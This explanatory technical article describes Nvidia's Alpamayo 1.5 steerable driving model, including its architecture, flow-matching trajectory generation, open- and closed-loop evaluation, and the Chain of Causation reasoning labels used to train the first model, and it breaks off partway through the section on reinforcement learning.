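# Alpamayo 1.5, Nvidia's steerable driving model of March 2026

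## Driving models that plan a path and explain it

Alpamayo 1.5 is a neural network for developing self-driving cars. The chipmaker Nvidia announced it on 16 March 2026 at GTC, its developer conference, and published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) a few days later. The model takes in written instructions, video from a car's cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. It outputs a trajectory (a planned path for the next few seconds) and a short text giving the reason for that path. In the announcement, Nvidia (2026) called the model "steerable" because developers can influence the driving and set constraints by typing route directions and prompts.

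### One network in place of several programs

Self-driving software traditionally consists of separate modules. A perception module turns sensor data into a list of things around the car, such as cyclists and lane lines. A prediction module estimates where the moving ones will go in the next few seconds. A planning module picks a path that keeps clear of everything on the list, and a controller converts that path into steering and braking.

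This design is attractive because engineers can inspect every hand-over between modules. If the car hits a cyclist, they can check whether the cyclist was ever on the list. But the hand-overs also lose information. If the perception module has no category for a mattress lying on a motorway, the planner can't account for the mattress, because it works only from the list. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026), a paper on driving models, adds that errors accumulate from module to module and that the modules have inconsistent objectives.

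An end-to-end model replaces the chain with a single network that goes from sensor data to a path. The usual way to train one is imitation learning, which the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes as learning to match an expert's actions. The network receives a few moments of recorded driving and outputs a path, and training adjusts the network to bring that path closer to the one the human driver took. Nobody has to decide in advance what belongs on the list. The method needs a great deal of recorded driving, which car fleets supply.

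Copying human drivers works well in ordinary traffic but badly in rare situations, which the field calls the "long tail". Part of the reason is that a large set of recordings may hold thousands of hours of following the car in front and only a few seconds of a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Getting those seconds wrong barely raises a network's training error. Copying also doesn't teach the network why the driver acted. It can learn to brake whenever the car ahead brakes without learning that both drivers were braking for the officer. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper on the first model in the family (now called Alpamayo 1), blames the weakness on both the shortage of examples and the poor grasp of cause and effect.

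A small error by an imitating network can also turn an ordinary situation into a rare one. Good drivers seldom drift half a metre towards the kerb, so recordings contain few examples of getting back from there. Once the network drifts into a position its training hardly covered, its next output is likely to be worse, and the error grows. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model. After further training on human recordings alone, the model failed outright in 91 of 433 scenes, most often by leaving the road or the route. The researchers also trained a version on positions the model had got itself into, with a corrected path back from each. Failures fell to about 35, and most of that improvement disappeared when the correction examples were removed.

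### Why give a driving model language

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is one attempt at the long-tail problem. Developers start with a vision-language model, a network that has learned from large amounts of images and text and can answer questions about a photograph. They then train it further until it outputs actions, as *SteerVLA* (2026) explains. These actions can be a robot arm's movements or, in Alpamayo's case, a driving path. Developers hope that a network with some general knowledge of mattresses and police officers won't need to encounter every combination of them on the road first.

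Language also gives people a way to inspect a model's reasoning and give it explicit commands. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* points out that an end-to-end model without language offers no principled way to do either. This is a loss compared with the old modules, which at least produced a list people could read.

Alpamayo models write the reason for a path before they generate the path itself. Each part of the output depends on everything before it, so the path depends on the written reason as well as on the camera images and the car's recent motion. Text generated after the path could describe it but not affect it. In an example that Nvidia published for Alpamayo 1, the car is passing roadworks. The model's text begins "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones", and the path bends left.

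*Alpamayo-R1* gives several arguments for having a driving model write out its reasoning. Language models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, and driving involves hard problems. Engineers can read the text when something goes wrong, and a separate program could check it while the car is moving. A training procedure can also grade the text, which gives the model more to learn from than the path alone.

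The text is one more output of the network, and nothing in the basic design forces the path to agree with it, so the argument about readability is weaker than it looks. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that when the model learned to give reasons purely by imitation, some traces cited causes that were not in the scene, and some contradicted the path that followed. Nvidia added more training to reduce these faults. Writing the text also takes time, and at 100 km/h a car covers almost three metres in a tenth of a second.

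### Tests against a recording

The easiest way to test a driving model is to show it a recording of a drive, have it plan a path, and compare that path with what the human driver did next. This is called an open-loop test because the model's path has no effect on the next frame of the recording.

The usual score for the Alpamayo models is minADE, short for minimum average displacement error. The model produces several paths for the same moment. For each one, the tester measures the distance between the predicted and the recorded position at every time step and takes the average. The smallest average is the score:

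minADE = min over k of (1/T) Σₜ ‖pₖ(t) − g(t)‖

Here pₖ(t) is the position at step t on predicted path k, g(t) is the human driver's position at that step, and T is the number of steps.

Suppose a model predicts two paths over three time steps, and the human driver went straight. Path A also goes straight, but a little too slowly, and is 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 metres from the recorded positions, an average of 0.6 metres. Path B turns right and is 1, 4 and 10 metres away, an average of 5 metres. The minimum average displacement error (minADE) is 0.6 metres, because only the closest path counts. The test for Alpamayo 1.5 uses six paths, each with 64 points spread over 6.4 seconds, according to Nvidia's model card, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026).

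minADE counts only the closest path so that a model isn't penalised for offering other good ones. At a junction, for example, left and right may both be good, even if the driver went left. But a car can follow only one path, and minADE doesn't measure whether the model would pick a good one. The path a model rates most likely can be much further off than the closest one. In *Alpamayo-R1*, a small version of the model had a minADE of 0.955 metres, while in another table the path that a comparable version rated most likely was off by 2.12 metres on average. The comparison is rough because the two tables may not cover exactly the same clips.

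A more serious problem with testing on recordings is that an error in one frame has no effect on the next, so a drift towards the kerb never builds up. The size of an error in metres is also a poor measure of its danger. Being half a metre off towards a parked lorry is worse than being two metres short in an empty lane.

*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) tested a driving model called VaVAM in a simulator and measured how far its planned paths were from the human path. The median distance was 1.2 metres in episodes that ended in a collision and 2.0 metres in episodes the model completed, so the plans that led to crashes were more human-like. Part of this difference could come from which scenes happen to produce crashes. The paper avoids that problem in a second experiment, which compares the same episodes with and without a correction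 to the planned paths. Shifting the paths by only centimetres raised VaVAM's driving score by 16.5 points and that of another model, UniAD, by 9.5. For UniAD, the shift was slightly away from the human path.

More elaborate open-loop tests predict driving ability better, though not reliably. NAVSIM, a popular benchmark, has the model plan once from recorded images, then simulates the plan for a few seconds. It scores the result on avoiding collisions, making progress and other criteria. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared NAVSIM scores with results from a benchmark in which models drive in simulation. Across eight methods the rank correlation was 0.90, which is high, but some methods still swapped places. Gao and colleagues found one such swap when they ran other people's models in Nvidia's simulator. A planner called DrivoR beat the unmodified openpilot by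 93.7 to 82.0 on NAVSIM but lost to it narrowly, by 0.349 to 0.377, in the simulator. A low minADE is best read as a sign that a model has learned what human driving looks like, not as evidence that it can drive.

### Tests in a simulator

In a closed-loop test, the car follows the model's planned path, and its new position determines what the cameras show next. Nvidia's open-source simulator for these tests, AlpaSim, initially came with about 900 scenes of 20 seconds each.

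Software reconstructs the scenes in three dimensions from recordings of real drives. It uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs of colour and adjusts them until the view from the original camera positions matches the video. At each step of the simulation, a renderer draws what the cameras would show from the car's current position, and the driving model uses those images to produce a path. A controller steers the simulated car along the path, a physics model calculates where it ends up, and the renderer draws the next images from there. If the car has drifted a metre to the left of where the human drove, the new images show the street from a metre to the left.

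Those new views become less reliable farther from the recorded path, because the original cameras never went there. Even on that path, they do not quite match real images. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven ways of rebuilding recorded streets, but not AlpaSim. UniAD's score for detecting other road users was 0.380 out of 1 on real images and at most 0.265 on the rebuilt streets. A model may therefore fail in this kind of simulator because of flaws in the images. In its tests for *Alpamayo-R1*, Nvidia excluded any failure more than 4 metres from the recorded path.

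The other cars and pedestrians in those tests were replays too, and repeated their recorded motion whatever the simulated car did. If it slowed down where the human driver had not, the car behind did not react. Li and colleagues measured the effect with four driving models in their own simulator. With replayed traffic, 39 to 47% of episodes ended in a collision. Most of these collisions were not the model's fault, because replayed cars drove into the simulated car when it was no longer where the human driver had been. When the researchers let the traffic brake, such collisions dropped from 195 to 9 in 656 matched episodes, and the ranking of the four models stayed the same. Replay is thus a bigger problem for estimating how often a model crashes than for choosing between models.

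The AlpaSim score is the total number of kilometres a model drives divided by its number of failures. In *Alpamayo-R1*, a failure was either leaving the drivable area or a "close encounter" with another road user, and each run stopped at the first failure. A second version of the score excluded close encounters from behind, which partly addresses the replay problem.

The score of 1.5, which would be terrible on a real road, does not estimate how often the car would fail on an ordinary trip, because Nvidia picked the 75 scenes in that paper for being crowded and difficult. It is also hard to compare with scores outside its own table, because the set of scenes has since changed and what counts as a failure can change with the software. Nvidia's reference page for Alpamayo, last updated in August 2026, describes the score as a composite with no published external definition, although Nvidia's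 own 2025 paper gives one. Gao and colleagues' AlpaSim figures use a different scale, from 0 to 1, which follows the rules of a public competition. Nvidia's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) reports that the competition's organisers had to re-score every entry in October 2026 after they found that the software was recording false failures.

### Level 4, and models too big for the car

Nvidia presents Alpamayo as a step towards "Level 4" driving, a term from the 0-to-5 scale published by SAE International, an engineering association. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes but a human must watch the road the whole time, as with openpilot. At Level 3, the human may look away but must take over when the car alerts them. At Level 4, the car needs no human driver within set areas and conditions, such as one city in reasonable weather. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat is Level 4. Level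 5 would remove those limits.

This is why the long tail gets so much attention. If a Level 2 system fails once in a thousand kilometres, a person is there to take over. At Level 4, the software has to deal with the police officer and the mattress by itself. *Alpamayo-R1* says that existing end-to-end models fall well short of Level 4, and presents its own approach only as a practical path towards it.

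Nvidia does not expect the published Alpamayo models to run in customers' cars. Alpamayo 1.5 has about 10 billion parameters and needs a graphics processor with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, while Gao and colleagues' adapted openpilot runs in 1.3 gigabytes. Nvidia proposes distillation, in which developers use a large "teacher" model to train a small "student" model. They first run the teacher on a large amount of recorded driving and save what it produces. Nvidia's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) suggests then training the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs or internal signals. Because the driving is recorded, the teacher does not have to run in real time.

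A model distilled from Alpamayo 1.5 can pick up its mistakes along with its skills, and usually loses some of the skills. Test results for Alpamayo 1.5 therefore may not hold for a distilled version, so anyone who wants to put one on the road has to test it separately.

### Nvidia's product names

Nvidia sells or gives away several things for self-driving cars under similar names, and news reports often mix them up.

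| Name | What it is |
|---|---|
| Alpamayo | A family of open driving models. Nvidia also uses the name for the wider set of models, datasets and tools around them |
| AlpaSim | The open-source simulator for closed-loop tests |
| DRIVE AV | Nvidia's own complete driving software |
| DRIVE Hyperion | A reference design for the computers and sensors in a self-driving car |
| Halos | A safety system of hardware, software and tools, meant to keep AI-driven cars within safe limits |

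Alpamayo-R1 became Alpamayo 1 in January 2026 and later Alpamayo 1 Nano. Alpamayo 1.5 is now also called Alpamayo 1.5 Nano.

A carmaker can use DRIVE Hyperion, Nvidia's computers and sensors for cars, without running Alpamayo on it. The two are easy to confuse because Nvidia announced Alpamayo 1.5 in a press release whose headline was about four carmakers adopting Hyperion. One of the four, Nissan, was building its Hyperion cars around software from Wayve, a British developer of driving models.

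## How the first Alpamayo model turned camera video into a path

Alpamayo 1.5 keeps the design that *Alpamayo-R1* set out in November 2025. A large network, the backbone, processes the inputs and writes an explanation, called the reasoning trace. A smaller network, the action expert, then uses the backbone's internal state to produce the trajectory.

Nvidia's model card for the first model, *Alpamayo 1* (2025), lists 8.2 billion parameters for the backbone and 2.3 billion for the action expert. Nvidia lists the same sizes for Alpamayo 1.5. *VLADriveBench* (2026), an outside benchmark for driving models, also describes the two models as sharing an architecture, with the newer one trained further. Researchers' findings from the code of Alpamayo 1 should therefore mostly hold for Alpamayo 1.5.

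Two outside groups took the released Alpamayo 1 apart to make it run faster or in less memory. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, worked through the 3,462 lines of Python that Nvidia published for running the model. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) counted the parameters of each component:

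| Component | Layers | Parameters | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 27 | 0.58 billion | Turns images into tokens |
| Language model | 36 | 8.2 billion | Processes all the tokens and writes the reasoning trace |
| Action expert | 36 | 2.3 billion | Generates the controls that define the trajectory |

The model has about 11.1 billion parameters in total, although its full name ends in "10B". Nvidia's figure for the backbone seems to exclude the vision encoder.

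### Images, motion and text in one sequence

A language model works on tokens. Each token is a list of numbers that stands for one piece of the input, such as a word or part of a word. To use a language model for driving, Nvidia has to turn images and motion into tokens too.

The vision encoder described in *Alpamayo-R1* cuts each image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a list of numbers for each square. An image of 448 by 280 pixels yields 32 columns and 20 rows, or 640 squares. The encoder then halves the grid in both directions to 16 columns and 10 rows, which gives 160 tokens that each cover 28 by 28 pixels.

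Distant objects appear in little detail. If a camera with a 120-degree view produces an image 448 pixels wide, each degree gets fewer than four pixels. A pedestrian 50 metres away is then about two pixels wide and seven tall, and can fit inside a single token. This is one reason for a second front camera with a telephoto lens, whose 30-degree view makes the same pedestrian appear about four times as wide and tall.

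Most of the experiments in *Alpamayo-R1* used only those two front cameras. The released model adds a camera on the left and one on the right. It takes the four latest frames from each camera, a tenth of a second apart, so each decision uses 16 images. The model receives no older images, so a cyclist who disappeared behind a van a second ago is missing from the input.

Sixteen images at 160 tokens each would come to 2,560 tokens. The released model shrinks its images to 576 by 320 pixels, a little larger than in the paper's example. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1-10B (Vision-Language-Action)*, a guide to running the model on the company's in-car computer, allows up to 192 tokens per image and 3,424 for the whole input, so images can take up about nine-tenths of the input.

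Long sequences are slow to process, so Nvidia also tried encoders that compress several images together. One of them represents the surroundings with three flat grids, one seen from above and two from the sides. In the paper's example, the grid seen from above has 12 by 12 blocks and the other two have 12 by 6 each. That makes 144 + 72 + 72 = 288 tokens for each moment, however many cameras the car has. With seven cameras, that is about 41 tokens per image.

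In a test with four cameras, a version with 45 tokens per image had a minADE 4% higher (worse) than the standard encoder. Another encoder, Flex, compresses the images from all cameras and moments together, and had a minADE 2% lower than the standard encoder with only 8 tokens per image. *Alpamayo-R1* nevertheless keeps the standard encoder as the default, on the grounds that it suits a small number of cameras and a short stretch of video.

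The motion history consists of 16 past positions and headings, also a tenth of a second apart. In a sample from Nvidia's guide, the first point lies 13.57 metres behind the car and the last is the car's present position. The gap between neighbouring points shrinks from 95 to 87 centimetres, so the car slowed from about 9.5 to 8.7 metres per second. The software rounds such values to a fixed set of levels and gives each level its own token, like a word in the model's vocabulary.

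The text prompt comes last. In the first model, it is a fixed request to output the reasoning and then the trajectory. In Alpamayo 1.5, it can also include route instructions and questions.

### The link between the text and the path

The backbone processes the whole input at once, then generates the reasoning trace one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the sequence. In the roadworks example from the previous section, each word about nudging left depends on the images and on all the words before it.

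This dependence works through attention. In each of its 36 layers, the language model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with the keys of the earlier ones and blends in their values, giving more weight to closer matches. This lets a token for the word "cones" draw on the image tokens that show cones.

Keys and values do not change once the model has computed them, so the software stores them in a key-value cache to save time. In Alpamayo, the action expert also reads this cache.

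The action expert also has 36 layers. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026), which studied Alpamayo 1.5, each layer of the expert attends to its own keys and values and to those of the backbone layer with the same number. This requires keys of the same length in both networks, so Nvidia gave the expert the same attention dimensions as the backbone and saved parameters by making the rest of it narrower.

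Jeon and colleagues found no other interface between reasoning and path generation in the code. The expert receives the internal state that the backbone builds up while processing the input and writing the sentence, but never the finished sentence as text. *VLADriveBench* reports a check that fits this. When its researchers fed the model's own reasoning trace back in as if it were new text and kept the random numbers the same, the cache and trajectory were identical.

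In this design, the path can contradict the text because the expert can draw on the images directly and give the text little weight. The cache holds keys and values for some 3,000 image tokens but only a few dozen words of reasoning (a typical trace in Nvidia's timing tests was 40 tokens long). The section on steering covers experiments on how much weight the expert gives the text in practice.

The model uses the same internal state to write the trace and to produce the path, but the two jobs place different demands on it. Kim and colleagues estimated how much each small unit of the backbone mattered for each job. The two rankings largely agreed up to layer 21 and then diverged. In the late layers, the units that mattered for writing worked mostly on text tokens, while those that mattered for the path also drew on images and motion history. When the researchers removed units that were unimportant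 for only one job, the model got worse at the other.

Nvidia used Cosmos-Reason, its own vision-language model for robots and vehicles, as the backbone and trained it further on questions about images and video. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that a version with 7 billion parameters scored 66.2% on LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes, compared with 62.2% for Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model of the same size from Alibaba. The released Alpamayo 1 may not contain the exact Cosmos-Reason model described in the paper. Jeon and colleagues point out that Cosmos-Reason 1 was based on Qwen2.5-VL, while the released code builds on the newer Qwen3-VL.

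### Acceleration and curvature instead of positions

A trajectory is a list of 64 future positions. For each tenth of a second, the action expert outputs an acceleration (how fast the speed changes) and a curvature (how sharply the car turns) rather than a position. A curvature of 0.05 per metre corresponds to a circle with a radius of 20 metres.

Nvidia first trained models to predict positions directly. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that noise in the recorded positions often made this training go badly. Even a small position error can imply a large acceleration. Suppose a car travels at a constant speed and the recording puts one point 5 centimetres too far forward. According to the recording, the car sped up and slowed down again within two tenths of a second, with a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared at the misplaced point, which is about as hard as a car can brake. A network that learns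 from positions can make similar errors in its output, and the car's controller then has to smooth them out.

With accelerations and curvatures, a fixed set of equations turns the numbers into a path. Nvidia uses the unicycle model, which treats the car as a single wheel that rolls forwards and turns but can't slide sideways:

vᵢ₊₁ = vᵢ + ΔT · aᵢ

θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ + ΔT · κᵢ · vᵢ + ½ · ΔT² · κᵢ · aᵢ

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + ½ · ΔT · (vᵢ cos θᵢ + vᵢ₊₁ cos θᵢ₊₁)

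yᵢ₊₁ = yᵢ + ½ · ΔT · (vᵢ sin θᵢ + vᵢ₊₁ sin θᵢ₊₁)

Here v is the speed, a the acceleration, θ the direction the car points in, κ the curvature, and x and y the car's position seen from above. ΔT is 0.1 seconds. The second equation multiplies the curvature by the distance travelled, since curvature is the amount of turning per metre. The last two equations update the car's position using the average of its velocity at the start and end of the step.

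For example, a car might be at x = 0 and y = 0, pointing along the x axis and driving at 10 metres per second. The expert outputs an acceleration of −1 m/s² and a curvature of 0.05 per metre.

- The new speed is 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 9.9 m/s.
- The new direction is 0.1 × 0.05 × 10 − ½ × 0.01 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.04975 radians, or just under 3 degrees.
- The car has moved ½ × 0.1 × (10 + 9.9 × cos 0.04975) ≈ 0.994 metres ahead.
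- It has moved ½ × 0.1 × (0 + 9.9 × sin 0.04975) ≈ 0.025 metres to the side.

The next step starts from these values, and after 64 steps the trajectory is complete. No learning takes place in this part of the program.

The equations rule out sideways jumps but allow any acceleration and any curvature, so the resulting plans are only partly what *Alpamayo-R1* calls "dynamically feasible". The turn in the example requires a sideways acceleration of about 5 m/s², which is a hard corner. At 30 metres per second, the same curvature would require 45 m/s², far more than ordinary tyres can provide, but the equations would still allow it. The model has to learn a car's physical limits from its training data.

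Errors also build up along the path, because every position depends on all the controls before it. If the acceleration is wrong by a steady 0.1 m/s², the final point is about 2 metres off. A new plan normally replaces the old one long before the car reaches its end, but minADE still includes the later points.

Recordings contain positions, so Nvidia derives the training controls from them. It looks for the accelerations and curvatures whose path comes closest to the recorded one, with a penalty that suppresses rapid jitter. This removes much of the sensor noise before training begins.

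### Flow matching

The action expert outputs 64 accelerations and 64 curvatures, or 128 numbers. The simplest training method, having it predict the recorded numbers directly, fails when there are several good answers. If half the drivers in the recordings pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the prediction with the smallest average error goes straight into the obstacle.

Flow matching avoids this by starting from 128 random numbers, which the expert adjusts step by step until they form a plausible set of controls. Different random numbers can lead to different paths, some to the left of the obstacle and some to the right. Nvidia also calls this part of the model "diffusion-based", after an older family of methods that likewise turn random noise into data in small steps.

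Each training example combines the recorded controls a with fresh random noise ε. The software picks a number t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

aₜ = t · a + (1 − t) · ε

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the recorded controls. The expert receives the mixture, the value of t and the backbone's cache. Its task is to predict the direction from the noise to the controls:

u = a − ε

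Training reduces the squared difference between the expert's prediction and the target u. *AdaVLA* (2026), a paper on speeding up this kind of model, points out that u does not depend on t, so each training example describes a straight line from noise to data.

For example, suppose the recorded control is −1.0 and the noise is 0.6. The target is −1.0 − 0.6 = −1.6. At t = 0.25, the mixture is 0.25 × (−1.0) + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.2. The expert receives 0.2 and should output −1.6.

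When the model drives, there are no recorded controls. The software starts from noise, asks the expert for a direction, moves a tenth of the way and asks again:

aₜ₊₀.₁ = aₜ + 0.1 · v

Here v is the expert's prediction. Ten such steps lead from t = 0 to t = 1. In each step, the expert processes all 64 time steps of the trajectory at once, whereas the backbone generates its text one token at a time.

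The expert needs more than one step, even though the training lines are straight. It receives only the mixture, with nothing to identify the recording it came from. Lines from many pairs of noise and controls pass through the same point, so the best prediction there is the average of their directions.

Suppose +1 means passing the obstacle on the left and −1 means passing it on the right, with both equally common. Suppose also that the noise starts at 0.3 and the expert is perfectly trained. At t = 0 the expert has no information about which side to choose, so its prediction points to the average of the two, which is 0. A single large step would land there, in the obstacle. With ten small steps, the value first drifts down to 0.21 at the halfway point. By then its position carries information, because a mixture above zero is more likely to have come from a left-hand pass. The predictions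 begin to shift towards the left, and the value climbs to 0.37 after seven steps and +1 after ten. A start at −0.3 ends at −1.

When a developer asks for several trajectories, Alpamayo 1 by default also writes a separate reasoning trace for each, so the paths could differ because of the text as well as the noise. When Jeon and colleagues made all the trajectories share a single trace, the variety of the paths did not drop meaningfully, so most of it evidently comes from the noise.

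### A second version of the trajectory for training

During training, the backbone also learns to predict the trajectory as tokens. The software divides the ranges of possible accelerations and curvatures into equal intervals and gives each interval its own token. A trajectory has 64 time steps with two values each, so it becomes 128 tokens. These tokens follow the reasoning trace in the training sequence, and the backbone learns to predict them the same way it learns to predict words.

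The finished model never writes trajectory tokens when it drives. In the detailed description in *Alpamayo-R1*, the action expert reads only the stored state for the images, motion history and reasoning trace. Kim and colleagues describe Alpamayo 1.5 in the same way. A caption in *Alpamayo-R1* seems to contradict this by describing the expert as converting trajectory tokens into a smooth path.

The 128 tokens are useful because, to predict them correctly, the backbone must learn to extract whatever in the images and text determines how the car will move, and store it in the keys and values of the earlier tokens. The action expert later uses those same keys and values.

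*Alpamayo-R1* adds two other reasons. If reasoning and trajectory are both made of tokens, one standard training method can teach the model both together and link them. Tokens also make reinforcement learning easier. This training scores the model's outputs and makes the better ones more probable, which requires knowing how probable each output was. A language model already calculates this for every token, but the probability of a finished path is much harder to compute with flow matching.

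Training the action expert, by contrast, does not change the backbone. Networks learn through gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Gradients from the expert could travel back into the backbone and alter its weights, but Nvidia blocks them at the cache. The expert therefore learns to use the backbone's internal state as it is, and the backbone learns about driving paths from the trajectory tokens.

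*Alpamayo-R1* says little about the reason for the block, except that the design resembles a robotics method known as knowledge insulation. The usual argument for that method is that a new action expert starts with random weights, so its first gradients are nearly meaningless and could damage what the backbone has learned from text and images. The divergence that Kim and colleagues measured in the late layers also suggests that training for the path alone could weaken units the model needs for its text. But *Alpamayo-R1* doesn't compare training with and without the block, so how much the block helps Alpamayo is unknown.

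The block also has a drawback. If the cache lacks a detail the expert needs, such as the exact distance to a kerb, the expert's errors can't train the backbone to include it. Only the token training can, and it uses rounded values. The model also learns the two versions of the trajectory separately from the same recordings, and no training objective requires them to match.

### Flow matching against token-by-token output

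A simpler design would omit the action expert and have the backbone output the trajectory as tokens. *Alpamayo-R1* compares this design with flow matching, using two models of the same size that were trained on the same data and both received route information.

| Measure | Token by token | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|
| minADE over 6 seconds (lower is better) | 0.681 m | 0.644 m |
| AlpaSim score, without close encounters from behind (higher is better) | 0.59 ± 0.17 | 1.27 ± 0.34 |
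| Trajectories with acceleration in the comfort range | 44% | 97% |
| Relative speed of producing a trajectory | 1.00 | 1.16 |

The open-loop difference is small, about 5%. In the simulator, the model with flow matching drove more than twice as far between failures, and the two ranges do not overlap even though both are wide. The comfort figures may explain why the two tests gave such different results. As in the example of the misplaced point, a path can stay within centimetres of the human driver's and still require violent changes of speed. These jerks barely affect minADE, but a simulated car has to follow them.

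The token-by-token model in this test used a separate network to compress each trajectory into six tokens, instead of the 128 in Nvidia's training method, mainly to save time. The flow-matching model took five steps instead of the usual ten for the same reason. The small difference in speed is therefore a poor guide to how the full versions compare. In a separate timing test on a workstation graphics card, generating a full-length trajectory token by token took 222 milliseconds, compared with 8.75 milliseconds for five steps of flow matching.

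The choice of baseline also makes it hard to say what caused the improvement. *Alpamayo-R1* presents the result as evidence for both flow matching and the use of accelerations and curvatures. A model that wrote all 128 control tokens would have separated their effects, since it would use the same controls without flow matching. The paper reports the running time of such a model but not its driving score. Some of the gain in comfort may come from the unicycle equations, and some of the token model's poor score may come from representing 6.4 seconds of driving with only six tokens.

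## How the first model was trained to give reasons, and what that changed

Writing a reason before the path helps only if the reason relates to the driving. Nvidia trained its model for this in stages. The model first learned to predict paths from 80,000 hours of recorded drives in 25 countries. Nvidia then fine-tuned it on about 700,000 video segments with written reasons, which it learned to imitate. Finally, Nvidia trained it with reinforcement learning.

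### Explanations that explained too little

Other researchers had already published driving videos with written explanations, but *Alpamayo-R1* finds them poorly suited to training a driving model. Some explanations are too vague to teach a model much about which path to choose. One describes a person pushing a trolley towards the car and ends with "Please be cautious", which could mean braking, moving over or carrying on as before.

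Other explanations list things that had no effect on the driver. A caption for a motorway scene mentions that it is sunny and that there are no traffic lights. Another gives cones and a digger ahead as the likely reason for keeping the same speed, although drivers more often slow down for roadworks.

A less visible fault arises because annotators usually watch the whole clip before they write. For example, a driver might slow down for a junction two seconds before a child runs out from behind a bus. An annotator who has seen the child may write that the car slowed for her. The model receives only the video up to the moment of braking, which doesn't show the child, so it has to invent one to reproduce the explanation. Nvidia calls this fault "causal confusion".

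### One decision and its visible causes

Nvidia's remedy is a fixed format called the Chain of Causation (CoC). The annotator picks a driving decision from a closed list, names its causes and writes a short reasoning trace linking them to the decision.

The list has seven decisions about speed, such as following the vehicle ahead or stopping at a red light, and eight about sideways movement, such as turning or keeping to the lane. It does not include "be cautious". The definitions separate manoeuvres that look alike. In an "in-lane nudge" the car moves over to give an obstacle more room but stays inside its lane. In an "out-of-lane nudge" it briefly crosses the line and comes back, and in a lane change it stays in the next lane. Annotators choose at most one decision about speed and one about sideways movement, and the choice has to match the car's next action.

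The causes fall into categories such as road users, traffic lights, lane markings and the planned route, but there is no closed list of specific causes. Annotators record a cause only if it influenced the decision, so they normally leave out sunshine.

Nvidia also splits each clip at a "keyframe", usually half a second before the car starts to react, to keep later events out of the reasons. All causes must come from the two seconds before the keyframe. The six seconds after it show which decision the driver made.

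Some situations need a more careful rule for choosing the keyframe. For traffic lights, the keyframe never comes before the light changes. If a driver brakes 0.3 seconds after a light turns yellow, a keyframe half a second before braking would show a green light, and a trace about a yellow light would refer to something the video does not show. For a car that cuts in, the keyframe is the moment that car indicates or starts to drift across, whichever is earlier.

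Nvidia labels only clips that contain a clear decision. It searches its recordings for 11 types of situation in which the car reacts to an event and 5 in which the driver has to watch and prepare, such as waiting for a gap before changing lanes.

The released Alpamayo 1 receives images from only the last 0.3 seconds, a shorter period than the two-second window, so an annotator may correctly name a cause that appears in none of them.

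*Alpamayo-R1* gives an example from a junction with stop signs on every road. The reference trace begins with the decision to slow down and wait at the stop sign. It then lists the causes, which are the all-way stop, a black SUV coming from the left and a white car coming from the right. It ends with "Ego will likely proceed after yielding to these vehicles", where "ego" is the field's word for the car the model drives.

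The fine-tuned model's trace for this scene has the right decision and mentions the sign, the black SUV and a white pickup truck. It also includes "oncoming traffic", although in the reference trace the other vehicles come from the sides. Both traces go beyond the format's single decision by also describing what the car will do after it stops.

### Labels from people and from GPT-5

Nvidia aims for people to write or verify about a tenth of the labels. Its labelling tool separates the first two seconds of a clip from the rest. The annotator records possible causes from those two seconds, then watches the rest. If the driver did anything illegal or unsafe, the annotator discards the clip. Otherwise, the annotator writes the trace, which may cite only the causes already recorded, route directions and traffic rules. If none of the recorded causes explains the decision, the annotator marks the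 cause as unobserved.

A second annotator checks every label, and experienced auditors check 10 to 20% of them again. One of their rules is to prefer the nearest cause. If a car stops behind a stationary car, the trace should name the stationary car as the reason, even if there is a red light at the front of the queue.

For the other labels, Nvidia uses large vision-language models such as OpenAI's GPT-5. Software first classifies the car's motion ten times a second, using 14 simple categories such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left". Each change of motion becomes a keyframe. The labelling model then receives the video at two frames per second, the car's path and the list of motions. Nvidia prompts it to look for causes in the first two seconds and to use the other six only to identify the decision. The model then ranks the causes and keeps those that directly affected the decision.

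To check the result, Nvidia had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples. The questions covered whether the decision was right, whether the causes were present, and whether they explained the decision. GPT-5 agreed with human evaluators 92% of the time. CoC traces scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form traces. If the maximum score is 100%, the free-form traces scored at most 43%.

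GPT-5 may have written the labels it graded, although its agreement with people makes this less of a concern. The questions also follow the CoC format's rules, which favors CoC traces over free-form text. The result shows that the labels mostly have the form Nvidia wanted, but not whether they make a model drive better.

Nvidia also lists CoC data among the training data for Alpamayo 1.5, and has published manually verified reasoning labels for part of its open driving dataset. Nvidia says the larger Alpamayo 2 Super can write such labels itself.

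### From imitation to reinforcement learning

During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the correct text before it, so it only learns to predict a path after a good reason. When the model drives, it predicts the path from the reason it has just written, which may be wrong, and this training has not prepared it for its own mistakes.

The training error also measures only how well the model predicts the label's words, not whether the sentence the model writes is true. In one of Nvidia's examples, as the car approached a construction site, the fine-tuned model described ordinary traffic and wrote that the car was "not reacting to any specific agents or obstacles".

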